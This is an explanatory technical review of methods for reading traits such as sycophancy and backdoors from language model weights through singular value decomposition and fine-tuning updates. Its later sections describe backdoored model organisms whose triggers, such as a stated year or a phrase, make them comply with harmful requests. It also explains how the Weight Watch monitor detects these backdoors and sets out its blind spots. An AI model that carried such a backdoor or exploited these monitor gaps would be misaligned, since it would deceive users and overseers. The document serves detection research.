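# Reading behavioural traits from model weights with singular value and variance decompositions

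## What training changes in the weights, and what singular values measure

A large language model turns text into a prediction of the next piece of text through a long series of multiplications by tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Training adjusts the entries in these matrices. Everything a model has learned is therefore stored in its weights, including grammar, arithmetic and any habit of flattering its users. Several research groups have tried to read such habits directly from the matrices. They break each matrix, or the change that a stage of training made to it, into parts ranked by size, then try to work out what the largest parts do.

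Researchers read traits from weights mostly for practical reasons. Developers often publish a model's weights but keep the training data private, and testing the model through conversation shows only the behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A test set of any size will miss the backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger, even though the backdoor is in the weights.

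### Activations, the residual stream and the matrices that write to it

A weight matrix with m rows and n columns turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. These lists are activations, the vectors a model computes while it processes input. Activations change with the prompt, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), each token receives a vector, and a stack of layers revises those vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream through one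 linear projection and adds its result back through another, operations the paper calls reading and writing. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. It has several hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

In the Llama and Qwen families, each layer has seven large matrices, four in the attention block (query, key, value, output) and three in the MLP (gate, up, down). Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, therefore has 168. Zhong and Raghunathan analyse only the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, because only these two write to the residual stream. The output vectors of these matrices lie in the same space in every layer, and every later layer can read them. The input vectors don't share a space across layers, since the down-projection, for example, takes in the activations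 of its own layer's neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of coordinates. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single entry of a weight matrix therefore means little by itself. A useful description of the matrix has to stay the same under such a rotation, as its singular values do.

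### Fine-tuning, the update and LoRA

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains it further on narrower material, such as example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, or tasks with a reward. The update from a training stage is the weights after it minus the weights before it, ΔW = W_post − W_base. If the same activation a enters both versions of a matrix, the two outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. In later layers, the activations have also changed, so the effects of the updates do not simply add up from layer to layer.

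Updates vary widely in size between training stages. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) measured the three published post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries). Supervised training on example answers produced an update 9.8% as large as the weights. The two later stages, preference training and reinforcement learning, each produced an update less than 0.5% as large as the weights. Changes that small can be lost to rounding, because most developers release weights in bf16, which keeps eight significant bits per number. In those two later updates, 39% and 52% of the entries were exactly zero. In Altaf's first experiments, which stored the weights in bf16 during training, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the apparent update was an artefact of rounding.

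In many fine-tuned models, the update ΔW is the product of two thin matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method, which freezes the original d × k matrix W₀ and trains only B, with shape d × r, and A, with shape r × k, where r is far smaller than d or k. The model then computes with W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BA up to a constant scaling factor α/r. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

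A product of this kind can never have rank above r. If a LoRA adapter changes only sixteen directions in a matrix, that may simply be because the engineer set r to 16. Full fine-tuning has no such cap, and it also seems to change the weights differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared matrices before and after both kinds of training and found that LoRA introduced strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained matrix, which it calls "intruder dimensions". Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to strong directions already there. Much of the evidence on hidden behaviours comes from adapters, so it may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

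### Singular value decomposition

Any matrix can be written as a sum of very simple ones:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. The v's are unit vectors in the input space, all at right angles to one another, and the u's are unit vectors in the output space, also at right angles to one another. The σ's are the singular values, which are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. Each uᵢvᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix. The rank of the full matrix is the number of singular values above zero.

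What a term does becomes plain when an activation a passes through the matrix:

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each term of the update responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and adds a multiple of one output direction, uᵢ, to the layer's output. That multiple is σᵢ times the dot product of the activation a with vᵢ, which measures how much of vᵢ the activation contains. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, an online tutorial, likens each term to a neuron with an input direction and an output direction. The likeness is imperfect, since a neuron applies a nonlinear function in between, and different neurons' directions need not be at right angles to each other.

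The terms are ranked by how much the matrix stretches their input directions. Of all unit inputs, the matrix stretches v₁ the most. Of those at right angles to v₁, it stretches v₂ the most, and so on. The first k terms together form the closest rank-k approximation to the matrix, where closeness is measured by the size of the difference between the two matrices. This does not guarantee anything about behaviour. The SVD makes the directions perpendicular regardless of what happened in training, so if fine-tuning installed two habits whose directions overlap, the SVD will return mixtures of the two. If two singular values are equal, the SVD does not fix their individual directions, so any perpendicular pair in the plane they span will do equally well.

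The sign of each pair of vectors u and v is arbitrary too. Since (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ, software may return either version. Both have the same effect on any activation, because flipping v reverses the sign of the dot product and flipping u reverses it back. The decomposition therefore cannot show which direction corresponds to, for example, more flattery. To find out, a researcher has to check which way real activations point along v, or push the model's activations along u and observe the effect.

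### Energy share, stable rank and effective rank

The sum of a matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared singular values. The energy share of one part is its squared singular value divided by this total. Stable rank is the total divided by the largest squared singular value, which is the same as one over the largest energy share. In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin call this quantity "numerical rank" and use it as a version of rank that does not jump when a singular value changes from zero to nearly zero.

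For example, the update ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + 1u₂v₂ᵀ has singular values 3 and 1. Their squares, 9 and 1, add up to 10, so the two parts hold 90% and 10% of the energy. The ordinary rank is 2 because both parts are nonzero. The stable rank is 10/9, or about 1.11, which is close to 1 because the first part is much larger than the second.

Energy share depends only on the matrix, not on which activations the model produces. The second part has 10% of the energy, but it accounts for a tenth of what the update does only if inputs point in all directions equally. If the activation is v₁ + 5v₂, for example, the update adds 3u₁ + 5u₂ to the output, so the second part contributes more to the output than the first.

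Effective rank is a gentler count. Divide each singular value (not its square) by the sum of them all, compute the entropy of the resulting proportions, and take the exponential:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

In the example, the proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. The two measures can differ far more than this. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 0.5 has a stable rank of 1.25 and an effective rank of about 73. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank because stable rank can stay near one while many directions remain active, which makes it a poor guide to how far a matrix will compress. Stable rank depends mostly on how dominant the top direction is, while effective rank also depends on the many smaller singular values.

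### The noise baseline

A singular value of 2 could be large or small. Judging it requires some idea of what a matrix with no structure would produce, and random matrix theory supplies one. Fill an m × n matrix with independent random entries of mean zero and standard deviation s. Its largest singular value will lie close to

s(√m + √n),

a result known as the Bai–Yin law, which *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) sets out along with a sharper version for Gaussian entries. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with s = 0.01, the formula gives 0.01 × (64 + 64) = 1.28. The value hardly fluctuates. With Gaussian entries, the chance that the largest singular value exceeds 1.33 is below one in a hundred thousand.

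The same formula explains why the SVD can find things that inspecting individual entries would miss. A rank-one part with a singular value of 3, spread evenly over the matrix, changes each entry by only about 0.0007, which is roughly a fourteenth of the noise in each entry and too small to see. But its singular value is well above 1.28.

The noise matrix's stable rank is its expected sum of squared singular values, mns², divided by the square of its largest singular value, which gives mn/(√m + √n)². This is a quarter of the full rank for a square matrix, or 1,024 in the example, and a larger fraction for other shapes. Altaf compared real updates with this baseline. The table gives averages over the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 instruction examples. The three rank measures are percentages of the highest possible rank.

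| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random matrix | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| Effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Energy share of the top direction | 4.2% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The update looks almost like noise when its directions are counted, and Altaf reports initially drawing that conclusion. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measurements are accurate because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, and the tail holds most of the energy. The strongest direction here holds only about 4% of the total, compared with 90% in the worked example.

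However, a stable rank below that of noise is only weak evidence that a weight difference is a genuine training update, because subtracting the wrong base model can give a similar result. The published OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from the supervised stage had a weight cosine of 0.00 with the main published version of its base model. Its true parent was a different, mid-training checkpoint. Yet the difference between the two unrelated models had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% of the genuine update and far below the 33.6% of noise.

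Concentration also doesn't show what the training taught. Altaf fine-tuned the same model on Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled, which leaves little to learn beyond word frequencies, and got the most concentrated update, with 9% of the energy in one direction. Another comparison used one model trained on real preferences between answers and a second trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed in a random half. The first came to prefer the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second stayed at chance, yet their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. I think this is close to decisive evidence against reading a trait from the singular values alone at this model size, but it isn't evidence against reading the directions.

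The baseline needs extra care for LoRA adapters and pretrained matrices. An adapter's rank is capped, so it looks concentrated next to any full-rank noise matrix, and a random product BA of the same rank is a fairer comparison. For pretrained matrices, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) notes that a large network's weights approximately follow the random-matrix pattern before training, so later departures from it indicate learning. But singular values that stay within the noise range are not necessarily noise. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues removed 7,013 singular values below the estimated noise edge from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, fell from 66% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

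### Two meanings of "variance"

Writers often call an energy share "variance explained", which can be misleading. The term comes from statistics, where each row of a matrix is an observation, such as one person's answers to a set of questions. Once the average row is subtracted, the squared singular values measure how much the observations vary along each direction. The rows of a weight matrix are not observations, and nobody subtracts an average. So "the first component explains 90% of the variance in ΔW" means that the component holds 90% of the energy in that one matrix.

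Measuring real variance requires a collection of models. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a hundred copies of one base model, each towards a different personality, and treats each update as a single long vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which the hundred vectors differ most. A change that all the copies share equally, such as a shift towards a chat format, might hold most of the energy in every update yet contribute nothing to the variance, because PCA subtracts the average update. The first principal component could instead be a much smaller change that separates warm personalities from cold ones. VPD stands for adVersarial Parameter Decomposition and is unrelated to either meaning of variance. This method, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), learns a set of simple parts and tests them by worst-case ablations.

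### Traits, dispositions and three kinds of reading

A trait is a pattern of behaviour that someone has measured in a model's outputs. A standard example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A tester can measure it by asking the same factual questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user and counting how often the answer changes, which gives a score that depends on the questions used.

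A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under stated conditions, including conditions that have not yet occurred. Glass, for example, is fragile before anyone drops it. Similarly, a model with a backdoor is disposed to comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears, even if it has refused every such request so far. Safety auditors want to know about a model's dispositions, and weights are appealing because auditors can examine them before the conditions arise. But researchers can check a reading of the weights only against behaviour they have managed to produce, that is, against traits. Much of that checking uses model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can test whether a detection method finds it.

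"Reading the weights" covers three procedures that need different inputs. A reading from weights alone uses only the model's matrices, plus the base model's when there is an update to compute. Altaf's rank measures are an example. Such a reading can show that an update is concentrated, or that two updates point in similar directions. Linking a direction to a behaviour requires more, at least a way to translate the direction into words.

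Other methods take directions from the weights and then compare the model's activations with them as it runs. Zhong and Raghunathan extract the top 20 output directions from the update to each writing matrix, or 40 per layer. They record the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction on ordinary prompts, then flag any later prompt that produces a similarity outside that range. The method needs no examples of the bad behaviour, but it can detect the behaviour only when a prompt triggers it.

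A third approach compares a new model's weights with those of reference models whose traits have already been labelled through behavioural tests. It may not require running the new model, but it still relies on behavioural data from the reference models. If the new model's weights resemble those of the sycophantic reference models, it may be sycophantic too, but that inference depends on how accurate the tests were and on whether the new model acquired its traits in a similar way.

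## Singular directions of a single trained matrix

When a developer releases only a finished model, outsiders have no earlier checkpoint to subtract. They can still take the SVD of the trained matrices, but these contain everything the model learned, so any habit an auditor cares about is mixed in with grammar, geography and arithmetic. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitoring method without a base model, with mixed results. Most other work on single matrices has the more basic aim of finding out what one singular direction means.

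### Translating directions into words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, showed how to turn a singular direction into a readable list of words. Their method uses the unembedding, a language model's final matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A singular vector that lies in the residual stream has the right number of entries to be multiplied by this matrix, even if no prompt has produced it as an activation.

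They worked mainly on GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 24 layers. For each attention head, they multiplied the value and output matrices together into an OV matrix, which determines what the head writes to the residual stream when it attends to a token. They computed the SVD of this matrix, multiplied each output direction u by the unembedding matrix W_U, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. They did the same for the MLP matrices, using whichever set of singular vectors lies in the residual stream. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

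Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one head of layer 22, the second direction gave words about writing, the third and fourth gave words about recordings, and the seventh gave words about social media. Random matrices gave no themes. The first direction was usually uninformative, listing only very common or very rare tokens. Davis Brown, who had applied SVD to image-recognition networks, reported something similar: the top direction in one network tended to pick out a fur or hair texture that many classes of image share.

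Millidge and Black labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, 40 per layer, and accepted a direction if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted a theme. Most directions in the later layers passed, but most in the first five or so failed. To cover more models, they used GPT-3 to propose themes and a second prompt to check them. The check was loose, and in one of its worked examples the answer that a list containing "balloon", "feather", "flying" and "Wings" had no shared meaning was treated as correct.

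Several readers objected that a readable list proves little. One pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an information retrieval technique that applies SVD to a table of word counts per document, also produces themed lists, so a theme may reflect only which words tend to occur together. Others asked for tests on the model's behaviour, and Millidge and Black had run a small one. Deleting a "fire" direction from one head lowered the probability of the word "fire", on a prompt that called for it, far more than deleting the head's other directions did. Deleting an "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". But deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other layers do similar work.

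### How well the words predict the effect

The translation skips every layer between the matrix and the output. Those layers may transform what an early layer writes before it reaches the unembedding.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well the unembedding predicts a direction's effect on the output of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They pushed the residual stream along a direction and compared the resulting change in next-token logits with the predicted change. For MLP directions, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and about 0.91 in the last layer. For attention directions, the correlation varied less regularly with depth, reaching 0.53 in some early layers and 0.75 in the last. A word list from an early MLP layer is therefore almost no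 guide to the words that the direction promotes, even if the list has a clear theme.

Manvi and Tajreen took these directions from blocks of columns because they found that the SVD of a whole matrix captured less well what a layer writes on real text. In layer 12, the average whole-matrix MLP direction held 1.5 percentage points more of the output's energy than a random direction, while the average block direction held 12.2 points more. This gap overstates the weakness of whole-matrix SVD. Each method supplies 36 directions by default. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so they cannot share energy and can average at most 2.8% each. An average of 1.5% means that together they hold about half of the output's energy. The block directions' shares would add up to more than 400%, so many of those directions must be near-copies of one another.

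### Several functions in one attention head

Even an accurate word list doesn't show whether the model uses the direction. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) examined this in GPT-2 Small on three tasks. In the first, the model completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. In the second, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the third, it completes a range of years with a later year.

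Each singular direction was given a mask between 0 and 1. In most of the matrices, a direction with mask 1 receives its normal input, while one with mask 0 receives the input from a corrupted prompt, altered to change the right answer. The masks were then trained to keep the model's predictions close to the original while pushing as many masks as possible towards zero. On the pronoun task, the model could do without 96.8% of the directions, with accuracy falling only from 77% to 75%. On the names task, it could do without 91.3%, with accuracy falling from 79% to 70%. The result on the years task was weaker. The reduced model gave the same answer as the original only a third of the time, although many different years are correct in that task.

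Single heads performed several functions. Earlier researchers had described head 6 of layer 9 as copying names. In its query-key (QK) matrix, which determines the tokens a head attends to, one direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of any text than to later tokens. Another separated names (average score +3.5) from actions such as "went" (−4.4). Millidge and Black had never obtained sensible word lists from QK matrices, but Ahmad and colleagues interpreted the QK directions by running the model and observing which tokens each one responded to.

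The trained masks also reproduced the model's predictions far better than selecting the directions with the largest singular values did. Three OV directions from the pronoun task show that the size of a direction's singular value can differ from how much the model uses that direction.

| Direction | Singular value | Top words | Mean activation, "he" prompts | Mean activation, "she" prompts | Mask |
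|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, second | 8.87 | his, he, himself | +0.12 | −0.45 | 1.00 |
| Layer 10, head 9, first | 9.15 | her, she, herself | −0.27 | +0.65 | 1.00 |
| Layer 11, head 7, first | 22.07 | herself, her, hers | +0.76 | +0.77 | 0.00001 |

The layer 11 direction is equally active for men and women, so it plays no part in choosing between the pronouns. Anyone reading only the weights would still pick it as the model's main representation of "she", because it has by far the largest singular value and an unmistakable word list.

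The direction may still have an effect. The masking method swaps in the activation from a corrupted prompt, and here the two activations are almost identical, so the swap changes almost nothing. Deleting the direction altogether might change a great deal. Likewise, a trait that is active on every prompt would look useless in a test that only compares prompts.

To test for causation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of the gender directions with their averages for the opposite gender. Without amplification, this changed 83.5% of the "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of the "she" predictions to "he". Both figures reached 100% when they also multiplied the singular values by five. The unamplified result is good evidence that the model uses these directions. The amplified result is weaker evidence because such a large change takes the model outside its normal range, where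 it may act through pathways that are usually inactive.

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak apply a similar approach to MLP matrices across the GPT-2 family. They treat each rank-one part as a "detector" of an input pattern paired with an "effector" that carries the resulting output, and measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. Their method is orders of magnitude faster than training a sparse autoencoder, a separate model used to find features.

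### When singular vectors match features

The SVD uses no information about meaning, so it is surprising that its directions mean anything. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers an explanation for QK matrices. It defines a feature as a direction in activation space that represents some property of a token and plays a part in the model's computation.

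A small model with 20 known features in 10 dimensions had one attention head trained to attend whenever feature A was in the current token and feature B was in an earlier one. After training, the head's QK matrix had a single large singular value, with one singular vector along A and the other along B. The head has to give a high score to this pair and low scores to all others, and a rank-one matrix built from A and B does that most directly. When the head had to detect 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 still lined up with singular vectors. The features had moved during training until those in the 20 pairs were nearly perpendicular, which reduced interference between them.

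The match is exact only if features spread evenly in all directions. When they don't, Franco and colleagues prove for a single pair that each singular vector is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the feature and Σ describes how all the features are spread. At levels of unevenness close to the highest they found in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75, which is far better than chance but still corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees at 0.75. Correcting for Σ improves the match, but estimating Σ in a real model requires activations, not just weights.

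In real models nobody knows the true features, so the paper tests an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's attention to any one token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four singular vectors were typically enough for the heads involved in the names task. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same removed the pattern, so it depends on the particular directions.

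In these heads, the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values. This fits what Dewage and colleagues saw when they removed small singular values from LLaMA-3-8B. An auditor who reads only the top 20 or 50 directions may miss the ones that contribute most.

### The output layer of three models

No layer follows the unembedding, so none can distort the translation of its directions into tokens. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) took the SVD of this matrix in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each output direction gives every token in the vocabulary a score, so five lines of code can list the top tokens.

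The directions differed between models. In GPT-OSS-120B, the top tokens for the leading direction were punctuation and words such as "the" and "in", and those for later directions were software terms or capitalised words such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED". In Gemma, the leading direction had a singular value almost four times the next, and its top tokens were English words spelled with the long s of books printed before the nineteenth century. Miyashita infers that Gemma trained on many digitised old books. The pattern might also mean that these spellings were rare or absent in training. Millidge and Black had found that top directions sometimes collect the rarest tokens, and Miyashita notes elsewhere in the paper that tokens absent from training end up with output weights pointing in one shared direction.

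Several singular directions in Qwen were associated with words that Miyashita judged too unethical to publish. These directions appeared in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. Miyashita concludes that alignment training leaves such "problematic subspaces" in place, and recommends the analysis as a standard check before release.

The evidence for this is weak. The words are available only on request, so readers cannot judge how bad they are. The directions also scored below 0.20 on Miyashita's measure of coherence, the average cosine similarity between the output weights of the top tokens. These directions mix the offensive words with unrelated ones, so nothing suggests that Qwen has a direction devoted to harmful content. A model also needs output weights for an offensive word in order to quote it, translate it or explain why it is offensive.

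Comparing Gemma's base and instruction-tuned versions directly tests whether this reading tracks behaviour. The two versions gave virtually identical word lists, and their coherence scores differed by less than 0.003, even though one continues text and the other follows instructions. The training that produced this difference left the output layer almost unchanged, so an auditor reading that layer could not tell the two apart. Miyashita leaves the link between these directions and the model's behaviour to future work.

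Another problem is that the published code lists only the highest-scoring tokens in each direction. The signs in an SVD are arbitrary, so the code shows an arbitrary end of each direction and omits the other. Miyashita reports that some Qwen directions changed from brackets to words in several languages after instruction training, but a flipped sign could produce the same change without retraining.

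One result connects to the known behaviour of glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that cause erratic output, usually because they rarely appeared in training. Miyashita ranked tokens by how strongly they take part in the output layer's directions, and a well-known Chinese glitch token came near the bottom for GPT-OSS-120B. But the proposed cutoff flagged 9,819 tokens in that model, and nobody has checked how many of them cause erratic output.

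### From a list of words to a trait

A direction's top tokens alone can't show whether it is a sycophancy direction, because sycophancy depends on how the model's answer relates to what the user said and to what the model would otherwise have answered. For example, an auditor might find a direction whose top tokens are "yes", "absolutely" and "right", but "yes" is a sycophantic answer only when the user's claim is false, and is the correct answer when the claim is true.

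A word list shows which words a matrix can promote, but when it promotes them depends on the activations that reach it. The unembedding can also translate the OV matrix's input direction into words, so someone reading the weights might learn that a head responds to words about opinions and promotes words of agreement. Whether such an input arrives when a user is wrong still depends on the earlier layers and on where the head attends. The layer 11 pronoun direction shows that a word list can mislead even in a simple case, since its list was accurate but its activation had nothing to do with the choice the words suggested.

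Word lists are more useful for behaviour that consists of using particular words. If a model habitually recommends one company's products, the company's name might appear near the top of the word list for some direction, and the auditor could then test prompts about that company. Failing to find the name would be only weak evidence that the model lacks the habit, because a direction in an early layer can promote the name without having it in its list, and the SVD may have mixed the relevant direction with others.

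### Limits of the decomposition

The SVD of a matrix has at most as many directions with any effect as the matrix's rank, which is 64 for each head's OV matrix in GPT-2 medium. Many researchers think that models store far more features than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. If a model uses 10,000 features in a 768-dimensional stream, the SVD of any matrix can return at most 768 directions in that stream, too few to give each feature its own. Millidge and Black replied to this objection that a singular direction might represent a useful average of several similar features. Franco and colleagues found something like this in their small model. When a head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, the least important pairs tended to share singular vectors, though most of the vectors still matched single features. VPD avoids the limit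 by learning more parts than the matrix's rank.

Singular directions also have to be perpendicular, even when features are not. Take a matrix that writes two features in response to two perpendicular inputs, a₁ and a₂:

M = w₁a₁ᵀ + w₂a₂ᵀ

Suppose w₁ stands for flattery, w₂ for agreement, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The first singular direction points along w₁ + w₂ and holds 80% of the energy, while the second points along w₁ − w₂ and holds the other 20%. An auditor would find a strong direction for "flattering and agreeing" and a weaker one that contrasts flattery with agreement, but neither direction is a feature the model uses.

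Unequal strengths make only the stronger feature easier to recover. If the matrix writes w₁ (flattery) three times as strongly as w₂ (agreement), the first singular direction lies within about 3 degrees of flattery, but the second is 40 degrees away from agreement. A weak trait that overlaps with a strong, ordinary feature is therefore hard to recover, and an auditor should expect such overlaps in a full pretrained matrix.

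Near-equal singular values are another problem, because a small change to the matrix can rotate their directions a long way. Millidge and Black answered that the values in their OV matrices were reasonably well spaced. The directions in Qwen's output layer look less stable. Its first singular value is 135 and its second is 23, but the next eighteen fall only from 23 to 14, about half a unit at a time. Miyashita cites the Davis–Kahan theorem to explain why fine-tuning leaves the dominant directions in place. The theorem bounds the rotation by the size of the change divided by the gap between singular values, so the bound is much tighter for Qwen's first direction than for the others.

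Normalisation layers also make the sizes of singular values harder to interpret. Before each block and before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The effect of writing along a direction therefore depends on how much the other blocks have written. Gemma-2 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, so doubling every weight in one of its MLP output matrices would double all the singular values and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The learned factors stretch some coordinates more than others, and the SVD of the unembedding alone ignores them.

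*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) includes all these steps by replacing the fixed matrix with a linear map equivalent to the model's whole computation on one input. The SVD of this map therefore also accounts for attention and activation functions. But each input has its own map, so an auditor would again have to guess which prompts to try.

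## Singular directions of a fine-tuning update

If the base model's weights are public, an auditor can subtract them from the fine-tuned weights. Everything fine-tuning left unchanged cancels exactly, which removes most of the ordinary knowledge that makes the fine-tuned matrix hard to read. Grammar, geography and arithmetic remain only where fine-tuning changed how the model handles them.

ΔW still contains every change the training stage made, intended or not. How much it contains depends on which earlier model the auditor subtracts. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the immediate predecessor of each model they study. For most of their backdoored models, this was a Llama 2 7B already trained to follow instructions, so the update contained little besides the backdoor. For five others, from a backdoor-detection competition, it was the pretrained Llama 2, so the update also contained the model's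 safety training.

A simplified calculation suggests why a backdoor might produce a strong singular direction. Suppose training adjusts one matrix again and again on a single fixed input v. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of g·vᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. After T steps with step size η, the total change is

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ,

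which has rank one however many steps there were. Real training uses many different inputs, and the input to each matrix shifts as earlier layers learn. But a trigger word repeated in hundreds of examples supplies a similar input each time, so its contributions should add up, while those from unrelated examples partly cancel.

### From the update to a monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan first posted their method, Weight Watch, in August 2025. It starts with the fine-tuning updates to two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection, and takes the top 20 output directions of each matrix's update. A model with 32 layers therefore has 1,280 directions. The method doesn't use the singular values after this selection, so it gives all the selected directions equal weight.

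The researchers then calibrate on ordinary traffic by running the fine-tuned model on conversations from WildChat (real chatbot logs) and UltraChat (synthetic dialogues). After each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between every token's activation and each of that layer's directions, and record the lowest and highest values. They keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's tokens, and leave out the last three layers for numerical stability.

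The monitor makes the same comparison for each new prompt. If any token's value falls more than 0.01 outside the range for any direction, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range to include that value. A second prompt with the same trigger might then go unflagged, so the published detection rates are for a trigger's first appearance.

Weight Watch uses the weights only to choose directions, then measures activations along them. An update writes along u only when the activation entering the matrix matches the corresponding input direction v, but the monitor does not measure this match. It measures how much of u is present in the residual stream, to which every earlier layer has contributed, including through weights that training barely changed. A flag therefore means that the model is in an unusual state along a direction that training altered, but the altered weights may not have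 caused that state.

One of the competition models shows the benefit of choosing directions this way. The twelfth direction from the attention output in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. An auditor who kept only the largest component would have discarded this direction. PCA on the model's activations also separated the prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included only 10. The SVD did not need new examples because the attacker's training examples had already shaped the weights.

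Even 20 directions can be a small part of an update. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter coding model and found that the top 10 singular values held only 10% to 19% of the energy in the weight differences. A behaviour could therefore depend on directions outside the top 20, although the low energy share does not show that it does. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), an audit of a released medical model, uses the spectrum of ΔW only to decide where to look and uses separate interventions to support claims about what causes behaviour.

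### How much traffic the monitor needs

Zhong and Raghunathan prove a bound on false alarms. Take one direction and n prompts drawn from the same source, the last of which is new. Any of the n prompts is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the chance that the new one does is 1/n. The chance that it has the lowest is also 1/n. A false alarm on this direction therefore has probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate chances:

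P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n.

For 1,280 directions, lowering the bound to 1% requires n = 2 × 1,280 / 0.01 = 256,000 samples. Leaving out three layers reduces the number of directions to 1,160, but keeping two ranges for each direction doubles the count to 2,320, which requires 464,000 samples.

In practice, the monitor needed far fewer calibration samples than the bound suggests. The backdoor experiments used about 45,000. With separate ranges, the bound for that number is about 10%, but the measured rates were around 1% or lower. One likely reason is that an unusual prompt tends to be extreme along many directions at once, while the bound adds up the chances of an alarm in each direction as though alarms never coincided. The tolerance of 0.01 also lowers the rates.

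The bound assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, so it would fail if, for example, a service opened in a country whose language was missing from the calibration data. The bound also holds for any set of directions, including random ones, so evidence that the singular directions of ΔW are useful has to come from how often the monitor detects its target behaviour.

### Backdoor detection

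All the backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger is one rare word in a "badnet" model, several words together in a "ctba" model, and any one of several words in an "mtba" model. The "sleeper" trigger is a statement that the current year is 2024, and the "vpi" trigger is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves and took the others from earlier work.

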